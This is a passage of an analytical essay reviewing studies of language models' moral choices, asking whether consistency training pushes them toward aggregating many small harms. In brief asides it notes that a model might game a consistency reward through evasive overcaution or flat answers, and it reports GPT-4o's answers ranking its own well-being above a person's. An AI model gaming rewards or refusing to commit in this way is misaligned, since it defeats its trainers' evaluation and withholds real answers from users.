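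Six models trained to reason at length had higher utility than their closest ordinary counterparts, and further training on human preferences also raised utility. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

The scores are evidence that models don't favor Taurek's coin toss, but they don't show that models would add up small harms. Everyone in the larger group stands to lose as much as the individual does, so followers of Voorhoeve and Scanlon would also save the group.

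Larger models come closer to people's choices in such dilemmas, though not necessarily by giving more weight to numbers. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, put 5,000 or 10,000 Moral Machine scenarios to each of 75 model configurations, nearly all from 2024 or 2025. Takemoto estimated how strongly nine factors affected each model's choices, including the number of characters, their age, and whether they were crossing legally. The distance between a model and people was then

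*D* = √Σ(*m*ₖ − *h*ₖ)²,

where *m*ₖ and *h*ₖ are the effects of factor *k* on the model's choices and on people's. A tenfold increase in model size reduced *D* by about 21%. But a model could reduce *D* just by changing how it weighs pets against humans. Even on the number of characters, a model that used to give numbers too much weight would come closer to people by giving them less.

### Harming one person to help others

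The best-known questionnaire study is *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked 15 models from 2023 and 2024 to rate their agreement, from 1 to 7, with nine statements from the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which psychologists use to study people. Five statements concern impartial beneficence, which means promoting the greater good even when it requires personal sacrifice. One of these says it is wrong to keep money one doesn't need when donating it would help others a great deal. The other four concern instrumental harm, which means harming some people to benefit a larger number. One of these is about letting innocent people die as collateral damage if this saves more people overall.

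Marraffini and colleagues conclude that most models strongly endorse impartial beneficence and reject instrumental harm. This pattern is not utilitarian, because a utilitarian accepts harming someone whenever the overall result is better. It better fits a person who gives most of her income to charity but would never kill an innocent person.

The pattern also doesn't show that models aggregate. Each recipient of a donation may gain far more than the donor loses, so someone who rejects aggregation entirely can still think that she ought to give. In the statement about collateral damage, the people who would be saved also face death, so someone who accepts only limited aggregation can add up their claims.

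The headline result also describes the smaller models better than the larger ones. The researchers discarded 5 of their 30 averages because the answers varied too much. Of the 14 remaining averages for impartial beneficence, 10 were significantly higher than the 3.65 that ordinary people scored in an earlier study, with Gemma 1.1 7B highest at 6.14. But GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B didn't differ significantly from people, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus scored lower, at 3.15 and 3.13. Since 4 means "neither agree nor disagree", those two models leaned slightly against impartial beneficence. The models were more uniform in rejecting instrumental harm, with nine of 11 scoring significantly below people's average of 3.31 and only Yi-6B significantly above it.

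*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) reports that more recent models also tend to follow moral rules. Sauter and Schirmer gave 22 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, dilemmas from MoralChoice in which one of two actions breaks a rule such as "Do not kill". For 19 of the models, the median probability of breaking the rule was below 50%, and at most companies the newer models were more reluctant to break it than the older ones.

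Sauter and Schirmer then added a phrase that spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, for example that it would prevent a greater loss of life. Nearly all the models became more willing to break it, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points. The researchers also compared the models with 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, and described some larger commercial models as "hyper-utilitarian". One dilemma was about banning a controversial user from a social media platform. When the phrase spelled out the harm that a ban would prevent, people became moderately more willing to ban the user, while some models reversed their preference completely.

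The label is too strong for these results. A deontologist who thinks that rules can be broken when enough is at stake could also change her mind about a ban. Some GPT-4 and Claude models reversed their answers just as completely when the added phrase described someone's "sleepless nights and anxiety". Most models also became more willing to break a rule for a family member, although an impartial utilitarian would give a relative no extra weight. The models seem to respond to whatever the prompt emphasizes, not only to benefits. People, however, moved most when a relative was involved (12 points) and least when the benefits were spelled out (8 points), which is the opposite of the order for the average across models.

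Groups of models accept direct harm more readily than single models do. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had six models rate how acceptable certain acts were, either alone or after six rounds of discussion between two or three copies of the same model. In "personal" dilemmas, where one harms someone directly, such as by pushing a person to save five, discussion multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 1.8 (*e*^0.594). Discussion did not significantly change ratings in "impersonal" dilemmas, such as those where one flips a switch.

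Despite the paper's title, the groups didn't become more utilitarian in every respect. According to the paper's text, discussion increased impartial beneficence on the Oxford scale for all the models, but the estimates in the table are negative for five of the six. The estimates for instrumental harm are positive for five of the six. For GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 and QwQ, both estimates were statistically significant and had opposite signs. If both columns use the same sign convention, one attitude strengthened while the other weakened. A shift toward utilitarianism would have strengthened both. In any case, an evaluator who let copies of a model discuss a dilemma to get a more stable answer could change the answer.

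Himmelreich's footbridge results showed that a model's willingness to sacrifice someone also depends heavily on how the question is worded. Even if that willingness were stable, it would be evidence only about whether the model accepts constraints on harming people.

### The reasons models give

A model's explanations could reveal more than its choices. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* used another model to sort the reasons models gave in the car dilemmas into 16 types. Eight types counted as consequentialist, such as saving the most lives, and eight as deontological, such as protecting the vulnerable. The researchers subtracted the deontological share from the consequentialist share, so a score of 1 means every reason was consequentialist and −1 means every reason was deontological.

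According to the paper's abstract, models' reasoning before a decision tends to favor deontological principles, while their later explanations shift notably toward consequentialist ones. The average score across all models rose from 0.05 before the decision to 0.23 after it, so the shift is clear, but the earlier reasoning was almost evenly balanced between the two. The earlier reasoning also varied by topic, with a score of 0.36 for dilemmas about age and −0.14 for dilemmas about gender.

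These labels are a poor guide to aggregation. "Egalitarianism", the idea that all lives have equal value, counts as deontological, but models that mentioned it more often also tended to save the larger group. This makes sense because someone who values every life equally has a reason to save five rather than one. "Save the strong" counts as consequentialist, but it has nothing to do with how many people are saved.

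*MoReBench* (2025) tested whether models could reason within a theory when told to. It included 150 dilemmas, 30 for each of five theories, and moral philosophers wrote the criteria for good reasoning in each. Fourteen models from 2025 averaged 65.9% on Kantian deontology, 64.8% on Bentham's utilitarianism, 58.0% on Aristotelian virtue ethics and 56.7% on Gauthier's contractarianism, which bases morality on agreements between self-interested people. Scores on Scanlon's contractualism, which restricts aggregation most directly of the five, ranged from 41.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72% for Qwen3-235B.

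*MoReBench* calls this pattern "partiality" toward deontology and utilitarianism, but a model can reason better with a theory without favoring it. Each theory also had its own dilemmas, so some of the gaps may reflect differences in difficulty. Even if the scores did indicate what models believe, the highest score was for deontology, which is not an aggregative theory.

### Exchange rates between lives

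Mazeika and colleagues came closer to testing aggregation by asking models about different quantities of the same good, such as lives saved in a particular country. From the models' choices they estimated a value for each quantity, using the same random utility model as in their main experiment. They then fitted a curve for each good:

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*,

where *N* is the quantity and *a* and *b* are constants for that good. The exchange rate between two goods follows from finding the quantities at which their curves have the same value.

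In the best-known result, answers from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Its answers also appeared to rank its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Both results conflict with utilitarianism, which gives equal weight to everyone's well-being.

The logarithm in the formula implies that going from 10 lives to 100 adds only as much value as going from 1 to 10. Someone who valued lives this way would be indifferent between saving 10 people for certain and tossing a coin to save either 1 or 100, because the average of ln 1 and ln 100 is ln 10. A totalist would toss the coin, because it saves 50.5 people on average.

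However, a logarithmic curve doesn't prove that GPT-4o values lives this way. The estimated values depend on how reliably a model picks one option over another. If a model aimed to save as many people as possible but distinguished 10 from 100 only as reliably as 1 from 10, its choices would also produce a logarithmic curve. Asking about the coin toss would help distinguish the two explanations.

Second, ln *N* grows without limit, so if *a* is positive, the formula implies that enough of one good is always worth more than any fixed amount of another. The method therefore assumes a form of aggregation and can't show that a model rejects it. Take the earlier example in which *n* headaches have a badness of 50*n*/(*n* + 49), which never reaches a death's badness of 100. Ten headaches have a badness of 8.5 and 100 have a badness of 33.6. A logarithmic curve through those two points reaches 100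 at about 45,000 headaches, so an evaluator would report an exchange rate that doesn't exist. To notice the mistake, the evaluator would have to ask about larger numbers and check whether the curve still fit.

Exchange rates also change with the task a model is doing. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models compare 50 outcomes in five contexts: while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and when given only the question. The overall rankings barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but the relative values changed much more. For the median pair of outcomes, the ratio of their values was 2.47 times as large in one context as in another. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most context-sensitive model in the study, the figure was 3.68. The value of preventing a death or adding a year of life, relative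 to receiving a large sum of money, typically changed by a factor of about 1.9.

A same-answer check that only rewords questions could miss this. In a related experiment, Trhlik and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B to compare countries on traits such as beauty and democracy. Its choices differed significantly in 37% of comparisons between contexts, but in only 10% of comparisons between paraphrases.

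These ratios don't show how a model trades off numbers of people, because every outcome about human life involved preventing one death or adding one year of life. Trhlik and colleagues interpret the ratios as showing how many lives in one region equal one in another, which is correct only if value is proportional to the number of lives. Under the logarithmic formula of Mazeika and colleagues, a life with twice the value of another is not necessarily worth two of the less valued lives.

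### The shortage of direct tests

Few researchers seem to have tested models directly on the questions that divide aggregative theories from their rivals. None of the studies above includes a choice between preventing one death and preventing a huge number of headaches. They also don't include questions about whether creating a happy person makes the world better, or whether a vast population of barely good lives would be better than a small population of excellent ones. Little is therefore known about whether models accept the total view on these questions.

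Such a test should offer a choice between two rescues, so that a constraint against killing can't affect the answer. Models have presumably learned the standard philosophical examples, so an evaluator should also include less familiar ones. For instance, a health official could have enough money either to cure one child of a fatal disease or to buy hay fever tablets for everyone in the country. A model that repeated a textbook answer about headaches might give a different answer about the tablets.

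### Whether the more consistent models aggregate more

The existing evidence is mixed. In the car dilemmas, models that gave the same answer when the options were swapped tended to save the larger group more often. In the questionnaire study by Marraffini and colleagues, however, the three models whose ratings of impartial beneficence varied least (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro) also endorsed it least. Some of the variation in ratings reflects real differences between the five statements, so it is only a rough measure of inconsistency.

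Sauter and Schirmer's results also go against a simple link between consistency and aggregation. The commercial models were close to evenly split on about 6% of dilemmas, compared with 14% for the open models, and they were less willing to break a rule (31% against 43%). The more decisive group was less utilitarian in this respect, though decisiveness isn't the same as consistency. None of these measures concerns small harms, so they don't show whether consistent models aggregate more in the sense at issue.

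Even a strong correlation between consistency and utility wouldn't show that consistency checks had made models more aggregative, because noise alone could produce some of it. Suppose every model chooses to save the larger group, except in a fraction *q* of the dilemmas, where it picks whichever option comes first. Over both orders, a model gives matching answers in 1 − *q* of the dilemmas and saves the group 1 − *q*/2 of the time, because position favors the group in one order and the individual in the other. A model with *q* = 0.6 has a consistency of 0.4 and a utility of 0.7, while a model with *q* = 0 scores 1 on both. Consistency and utility are perfectly correlated, although the models differ only in how often they choose by position. If they all chose to save the individual in the other dilemmas, utility would be *q*/2 and the correlation would be perfectly negative.

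An evaluator can remove this effect by looking only at dilemmas where a model gives the same answer in both orders. If the more consistent models still save the group in a larger share of those dilemmas, noise from option order can't be the whole explanation.

A common cause could still explain both consistency and aggregative answers. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had fewer cycles in their preferences. In the car dilemmas, models trained to reason saved the larger group more often. Better arithmetic and closer attention to the prompt could make a model more consistent and also more likely to take into account which group is larger. Training on human preferences is another possible common cause, since people may reward both consistent answers and answers that save more lives.

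The models also don't provide independent evidence. Mazeika and colleagues found that the values they estimated were more similar among more capable models, and they suggest overlapping training data as the reason. Seror gives a similar explanation for the uniformity in models' moral choices. A correlation across 20 models that learned from much the same text is weaker evidence than one across 20 unrelated models.

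To test whether rewarding consistency shifts a model's answers toward aggregation, researchers could train some copies of the model with a reward for consistency and others with an unrelated reward. They would ask every copy, before and after training, to choose between preventing one death and preventing many small harms.

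## What training for consistency does to a model's ethics

Developers usually train a model by scoring its answers one at a time. A consistency reward scores several answers together, so it can penalize a combination of answers without indicating which should change. A model whose answers form a cycle can remove the cycle by aggregating either more or less.

### Rewarding answers in groups

*Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should train for consistency directly. In the paper's main example, one user asks a model to confirm that the food additive MSG is safe, another asks it to confirm that MSG is harmful, and the model agrees with both. Each answer might earn a high score by itself, and the fault appears only when someone compares the two.

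They propose a function φ that scores a group of related questions and answers, giving 0 to answers that fit together and −1 to answers that don't. Someone has to specify which questions are related and what relation their answers must have. For a transitivity reward, the related questions would be the three pairwise comparisons among three options, and the answers would fit together if they formed no cycle. A defender of limited aggregation could object here that the options change with the comparison, so the three questions are not related in the required way.

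A developer can add φ to the usual training objective with some weight, or collect groups of answers from the model, discard the inconsistent groups and train it on the rest. Pres and colleagues describe the second method as the most common in earlier work. It moves the model toward a consistent pattern of answers close to its existing one, and it needs no answer key.

They don't want models to be perfectly consistent, and they warn that a model might satisfy the consistency condition φ in unhelpful ways, for example by becoming so cautious that it never says anything it could contradict. They also suggest that when users have different values, a model could be rewarded for following each group's stated principles and for not imposing them on other groups. A user who asked for limited aggregation should then get cyclic answers, and the model would be marked wrong for giving a transitive set.

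### Three ways to repair a cycle

In the three rescues, a model saves ten people's limbs rather than one life, 1,000 people's fingers rather than the limbs, and the life rather than the fingers. These choices form a cycle, and reversing any one of them produces a ranking.

| Answer reversed | Ranking, from first to last choice | A view with this ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Life over fingers | Fingers, limbs, life | Totalism |
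| Fingers over limbs | Limbs, life, fingers | Lexical priority for deaths and limbs |
| Limbs over life | Life, fingers, limbs | Lexical priority for deaths alone |

All three repairs get a perfect score for transitivity, but only the first is fully aggregative. The other two make the model less likely than it was before training to judge that many smaller harms outweigh a larger one.

No published experiment seems to have tested which repair a model makes, but the arithmetic of the training methods suggests that the least confident answer is the most likely to flip. Suppose a model saves the limbs over the life 95% of the time, the fingers over the limbs 90% of the time, and the life over the fingers 70% of the time. If it answers the questions independently, its answers form a cycle 60% of the time. If a developer discards those cycles, the totalist ranking makes up 64% of the remaining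 40%. The other two repairs make up 17% and 8%, and rankings that need two reversals make up the rest.

A model that learned to match the remaining answers would save the life over the fingers 25% of the time, the limbs over the life 88% of the time, and the fingers over the limbs 75% of the time. Because it answers each question separately, its answers would still form a cycle 19% of the time. More rounds of training would make it even less likely to save the life over the fingers.

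Rewarding the model directly for avoiding cycles has a similar effect. If *p*, *q* and *r* are the probabilities of the three answers, the probability of a cycle is

*C* = *pqr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)(1 − *r*).

Training typically adjusts something like the log-odds of each answer. The effect on *C* of a small change in the log-odds of *p* is proportional to

*p*(1 − *p*)(*q* + *r* − 1),

and the formulas for *q* and *r* have the same form. When all three probabilities are above 50%, both factors are largest for the least confident answer. With the numbers above, the 70% answer initially moves about three times as fast as the 90% answer and six times as fast as the 95% answer.

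The training does not inherently favor aggregation. If the model were 95% sure about saving the life over the fingers and only 70% sure about saving the limbs over the life, the same training would most likely teach it to save the life in both comparisons. The calculation also treats the three answers as separate, but in a real model they depend on the same weights. A model that learned "save the larger group" from one comparison might apply it to all three.

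### Adding a reward for scope sensitivity

Rewarding scope sensitivity could change which answer the model is least confident in. Suppose the model starts out 80% confident in all three answers, so the three repairs are equally likely, at 27% each. Training on scope might raise its confidence to 95% in the two neighboring comparisons, where many more people face a harm that is only somewhat less severe. If its confidence in saving the life over the fingers stayed at 80%, the probability of the totalist repair would rise from 27% to 65%. This too is an inference, not an experimental result.

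A scope rubric doesn't necessarily have this effect. ANIMA's rubric, for example, also rewards putting severe harm ahead of minor harm, which could make a model more confident about saving the life over the fingers. If all three answers rose to 95%, the repairs would be equally likely again.

Pres and colleagues also mention a kind of training in which each update holds some answers fixed and changes the others. If a developer held the two neighboring answers fixed because they seemed obviously correct, the totalist repair would be the only one available.

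Ajayi and colleagues suggest using their value ladders as a source of reward, because people can't trust an agent whose values in one situation don't predict its values in another. Since a flat curve passes their main test, a model could maximize that reward by ignoring every improvement. There is a hint of this in their results for GLM-4.5. The share of curves that never went down was 10.1% for the base model, which had only its initial training on text, and 79.5% for the finished model without reasoning. But the share with a significant upward trend was lower for the finished model (79.1% against 87.4%). The comparison isn't clean, because the researchers scored the base model by its exact probabilities, where even a tiny dip counts as a failure.

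### One score per answer

Much ordinary training already builds in a form of transitivity. Developers often ask raters which of two answers to a prompt is better, and then fit a reward model, which gives each answer a single score. In the standard Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that raters prefer answer *i* to answer *j* is

P(*i* ≻ *j*) = e^(*s*ᵢ) / [e^(*s*ᵢ) + e^(*s*ⱼ)],

where *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ are the scores. Like the random utility model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, this formula always produces a single ranking, so it can't represent a cycle.

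Suppose a prompt offers all three rescues, and raters comparing two answers at a time prefer limbs to life 95% of the time, fingers to limbs 90% of the time and life to fingers 70% of the time. The best-fitting scores rank the fingers first, then the limbs, then the life. Under these scores, raters would prefer fingers to life 65% of the time, but they actually do so 30% of the time. A model trained to maximize the score would save the fingers.

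This restriction doesn't apply when the three comparisons are separate prompts. A reward model scores an answer together with its prompt, so "save the limbs" can get a high score when the alternative is to save a life and a low one when the alternative is to save the fingers. A developer could therefore use a standard reward model to teach limited aggregation in pairwise choices. Voorhoeve's defense of limited aggregation similarly describes each option together with its alternative.

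Developers can represent a cycle within one prompt by using a preference model that takes both answers as input and predicts which one raters will prefer. Nash learning from human feedback, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere proposed in 2023, uses such a model to look for a way of answering that no other way beats more than half the time. With the percentages above, the solution is to save the fingers 43% of the time, the life 38% and the limbs 19%. Yet on Voorhoeve's principle, one should save the limbs when all three rescues are available, so the method can represent the cycle but usually makes the wrong choice by the standards of the theory that produced it.

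### More consistent, but no better at judging

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that consistency and good moral judgment do not always go together. The researchers rewarded a small Gemma model for arguing well, not for consistency itself, on the theory that better arguments would lead to better judgments.

The researchers collected 156 dilemmas from four classic works of literature and used a logic solver to check that nobody could fulfill both conflicting duties as encoded. The model wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from the standpoint of an assigned theory, such as utilitarianism or Kantian deontology. The same model then judged every pair of arguments in both orders, and a pair counted as a tie if the model's preference depended on the order. The researchers converted these results into a single strength score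 for each argument, using a version of the Bradley–Terry formula that allows ties. This conversion removed any cycles in the judgments before they could affect the reward.

The table compares the model before and after training. The last column is for the untrained model with four carefully chosen examples in its prompt.

| Measure | Before training | After training | Untrained, with four examples |
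|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options are swapped | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | Not tested |
| Sides with whoever tells the story, from both perspectives | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |

The first row comes from the high-ambiguity scenarios in MoralChoice. Training more than halved the effect of option order there, but accuracy on fables fell by about three points, and the model became slightly more willing to accept a user's framing of a problem. Putting four examples in the prompt, without any training, reduced order effects even more but made the model much more willing to accept the user's framing. Ranking the three versions by resistance to order effects would almost exactly reverse their ranking by resistance to the user's framing.

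The gain in consistency was also narrow. When the trained model judged arguments written by people, its preference depended on the arguments' order 38.5% of the time, up from 29.9%.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found that the model had learned a style rather than an ethical doctrine. On its second pass through the dilemmas, it used "must" and "should" more often and "because" and "though" less often than on its first. Most of the stylistic changes went in the same direction under all five assigned theories. Even when the prompt asked for a Kantian argument, Kantian vocabulary fell from 21.9 to 18.9 words per thousand.

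That finding concerns how the model argues for a theory it has been given. None of the measures in the table tests whether the model's own verdicts moved toward aggregation. The researchers also trained only one size of model, with one run for each setup, so the size of the effects could differ in other models or repeated runs.

### Labels chosen to fit together

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, optimized directly for coherence, but used it to choose labels. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, has a model label a set of moral statements true or false without seeing the correct answers. It starts with a few random labels, proposes new ones, and usually keeps a change if it makes the labels easier to predict from one another. It also removes contradictions, such as labeling both "A is better than B" and "B is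 better than A" as true. This rule excludes contradictions about a single pair, but not cycles in which A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A.

The researchers compared the results with human labels in ETHICS, a collection of short moral questions. The table gives the accuracy of the untrained model's direct answers, then that of the coherent labels.

| Model | Commonsense morality | Utilitarianism |
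|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65% to 86% | 52% to 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 67% to 96% | 49% to 60% |

For the larger Llama 3.1 70B, accuracy on the utilitarian questions rose from 76% to 82%. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the difficulty of these questions to the need to weigh trade-offs and add up consequences for different people. But their sample item requires neither. It describes two afternoons of hide-and-seek with a younger brother. In the first, he giggles whenever he is caught, and in the second, the game tires him out enough to nap without whining. The model has to say whether the first is more pleasant.

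A defender of limited aggregation can answer that question as easily as a totalist can, so the size of the gains is not evidence that coherence favors or disfavors aggregation. The gains may be small just because judgments of pleasantness are harder to predict from one another than judgments about whether an act was wrong.

Another of their tests uses an equivalence that most moral theories accept. They asked whether people have, or should have, various human rights, and varied only the group, such as a nationality or a religion. Untrained models gave the wrong answer 12.0% of the time on average, chat models 9.9%, and the coherence method 4.1%. The coherence method improved the answers here without favoring one theory over another, because membership in such a group doesn't affect whether a person has these rights.

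### Training toward a chosen view

Training can move a model toward a particular moral theory when it rewards answers that follow that theory. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 work out which action a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist would choose in each of 680 ambiguous dilemmas from MoralChoice. They then rewarded a small Qwen model for choosing and reasoning like a follower of one theory. Its alignment score on dilemmas it had not seen rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism and 0.450 for deontology.

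These scores run from 0 to 1 and are calculated by comparing a model's agreement with all three theories. They are not percentages of correct verdicts, and the formula can turn a modest difference in agreement into a large difference in score. The utilitarian label also doesn't isolate aggregation, since a dilemma about whether to break a promise in order to help one friend can separate the theories just as well as one about numbers of people.

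Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to match the preferences of a group rather than a moral theory. They drew profiles of citizens from US census data, had a language model answer as each citizen, and treated the answers as the views of a citizens' assembly. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B to reproduce the split of opinion on each question, which asked for a choice between two options. On test questions, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

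The target in that experiment was agreement with the assembly, not consistency. Because a majority's preferences can form a cycle even when no citizen's do, a model that copied the assembly perfectly would copy any cycles too. Whether the model aggregated would depend on what the simulated citizens thought about trading large harms against small ones.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh came closer to training for scope sensitivity. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,500 synthetic documents, such as policy memos and research abstracts, that associated AI assistants with concern for animals. This stage, called midtraining, comes between a model's initial training on text and its training as an assistant. The model scored 76.8% on ANIMA, against 40.4% for a model trained on a similar number of questions and answers about animals, and also did better on the scope-sensitivity part.

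The documents were much longer, so the model trained on them got about 27 times as much relevant text. A better scope-sensitivity score may also just mean that the model mentioned animals more often. The documents cover the benefits of considering welfare, but not whether many small harms outweigh a large one.

The advantage also faded with further training. After 2,500 examples of ordinary assistant training, the two models scored 47.9% and 41.7%, and after 5,000 the difference was no longer significant. Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) then found in *Helpfulness Hurts* that the content of the later training mattered a great deal. A midtrained model scored 60.2% on the English questions in ANIMA. Training on general helpfulness reduced this to 35.7%, while training on programming did not change it significantly (65.2%).

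Neither kind of later training was about ethics, yet one cut the score by 24 points. So if researchers compared a model trained for consistency with one given unrelated training, the result could depend on which unrelated training they chose.

### What developers ask of their models

The companies' own guidance doesn't tell models to follow a single moral theory. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to stay uncertain between moral views and to adjust principles and intuitions in light of each other. If Claude reaches a conclusion that seriously conflicts with values most people share, Anthropic wants it to take that as a strong sign that its reasoning has gone wrong, even if each step looks convincing.

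On this approach, transitivity is one plausible principle among others. A model that noticed a cycle in its answers about the three rescues would have to weigh transitivity against three intuitions, and it might reasonably stay unsure which to give up. The warning about convincing steps could also apply to a spectrum argument that ends with letting someone die to prevent headaches, although Anthropic's examples of shared values involve acts like murder and torture. Rewarding transitive answers in every case would fit poorly with this guidance because it would assume from the start that transitivity should override the intuitions.

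OpenAI puts more emphasis on what a model tells users. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, it asks models to describe the significant views fairly when people disagree, and to state plainly that violations of fundamental human rights are wrong. A model that followed this guidance would explain both sides of the headache case if a user asked about it. A forced choice doesn't allow that, and a reward based on forced choices would train models to habitually pick sides, which the guidance doesn't call for.

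Such documents can affect the results of later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about a set of guidelines before the usual fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which guidelines they had learned about first. Similarly, in consistency training, a model that had read that intuitions count as evidence might repair a cycle differently from one that had read that good reasoning follows a systematic theory.

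### The missing experiment

None of these researchers rewarded a model for avoiding cycles and then asked it to choose between one death and many small harms. To find out whether such a reward favors aggregation, they would need to measure the model's confidence in each answer before training. They would also need many sets of three harms, chosen so that the model was sometimes least confident and sometimes most confident in the answer that protects the worst-off person.

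The experiment should include a control group, a group rewarded for transitivity, and a group rewarded for both transitivity and scope sensitivity. Each group should include several separately trained models, because a single run could repair a cycle one way by chance. The final test should use harms that didn't appear in training, and the researchers should repeat it after a round of ordinary assistant training to see whether any change lasts.

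If training for transitivity always reversed the answer a model had been least confident in, the reward would be neutral between aggregative and non-aggregative theories, and the outcome would depend on the model's views before training. If models stopped protecting the worst-off person even when that had been their most confident answer, the reward itself would be pushing them toward aggregation.
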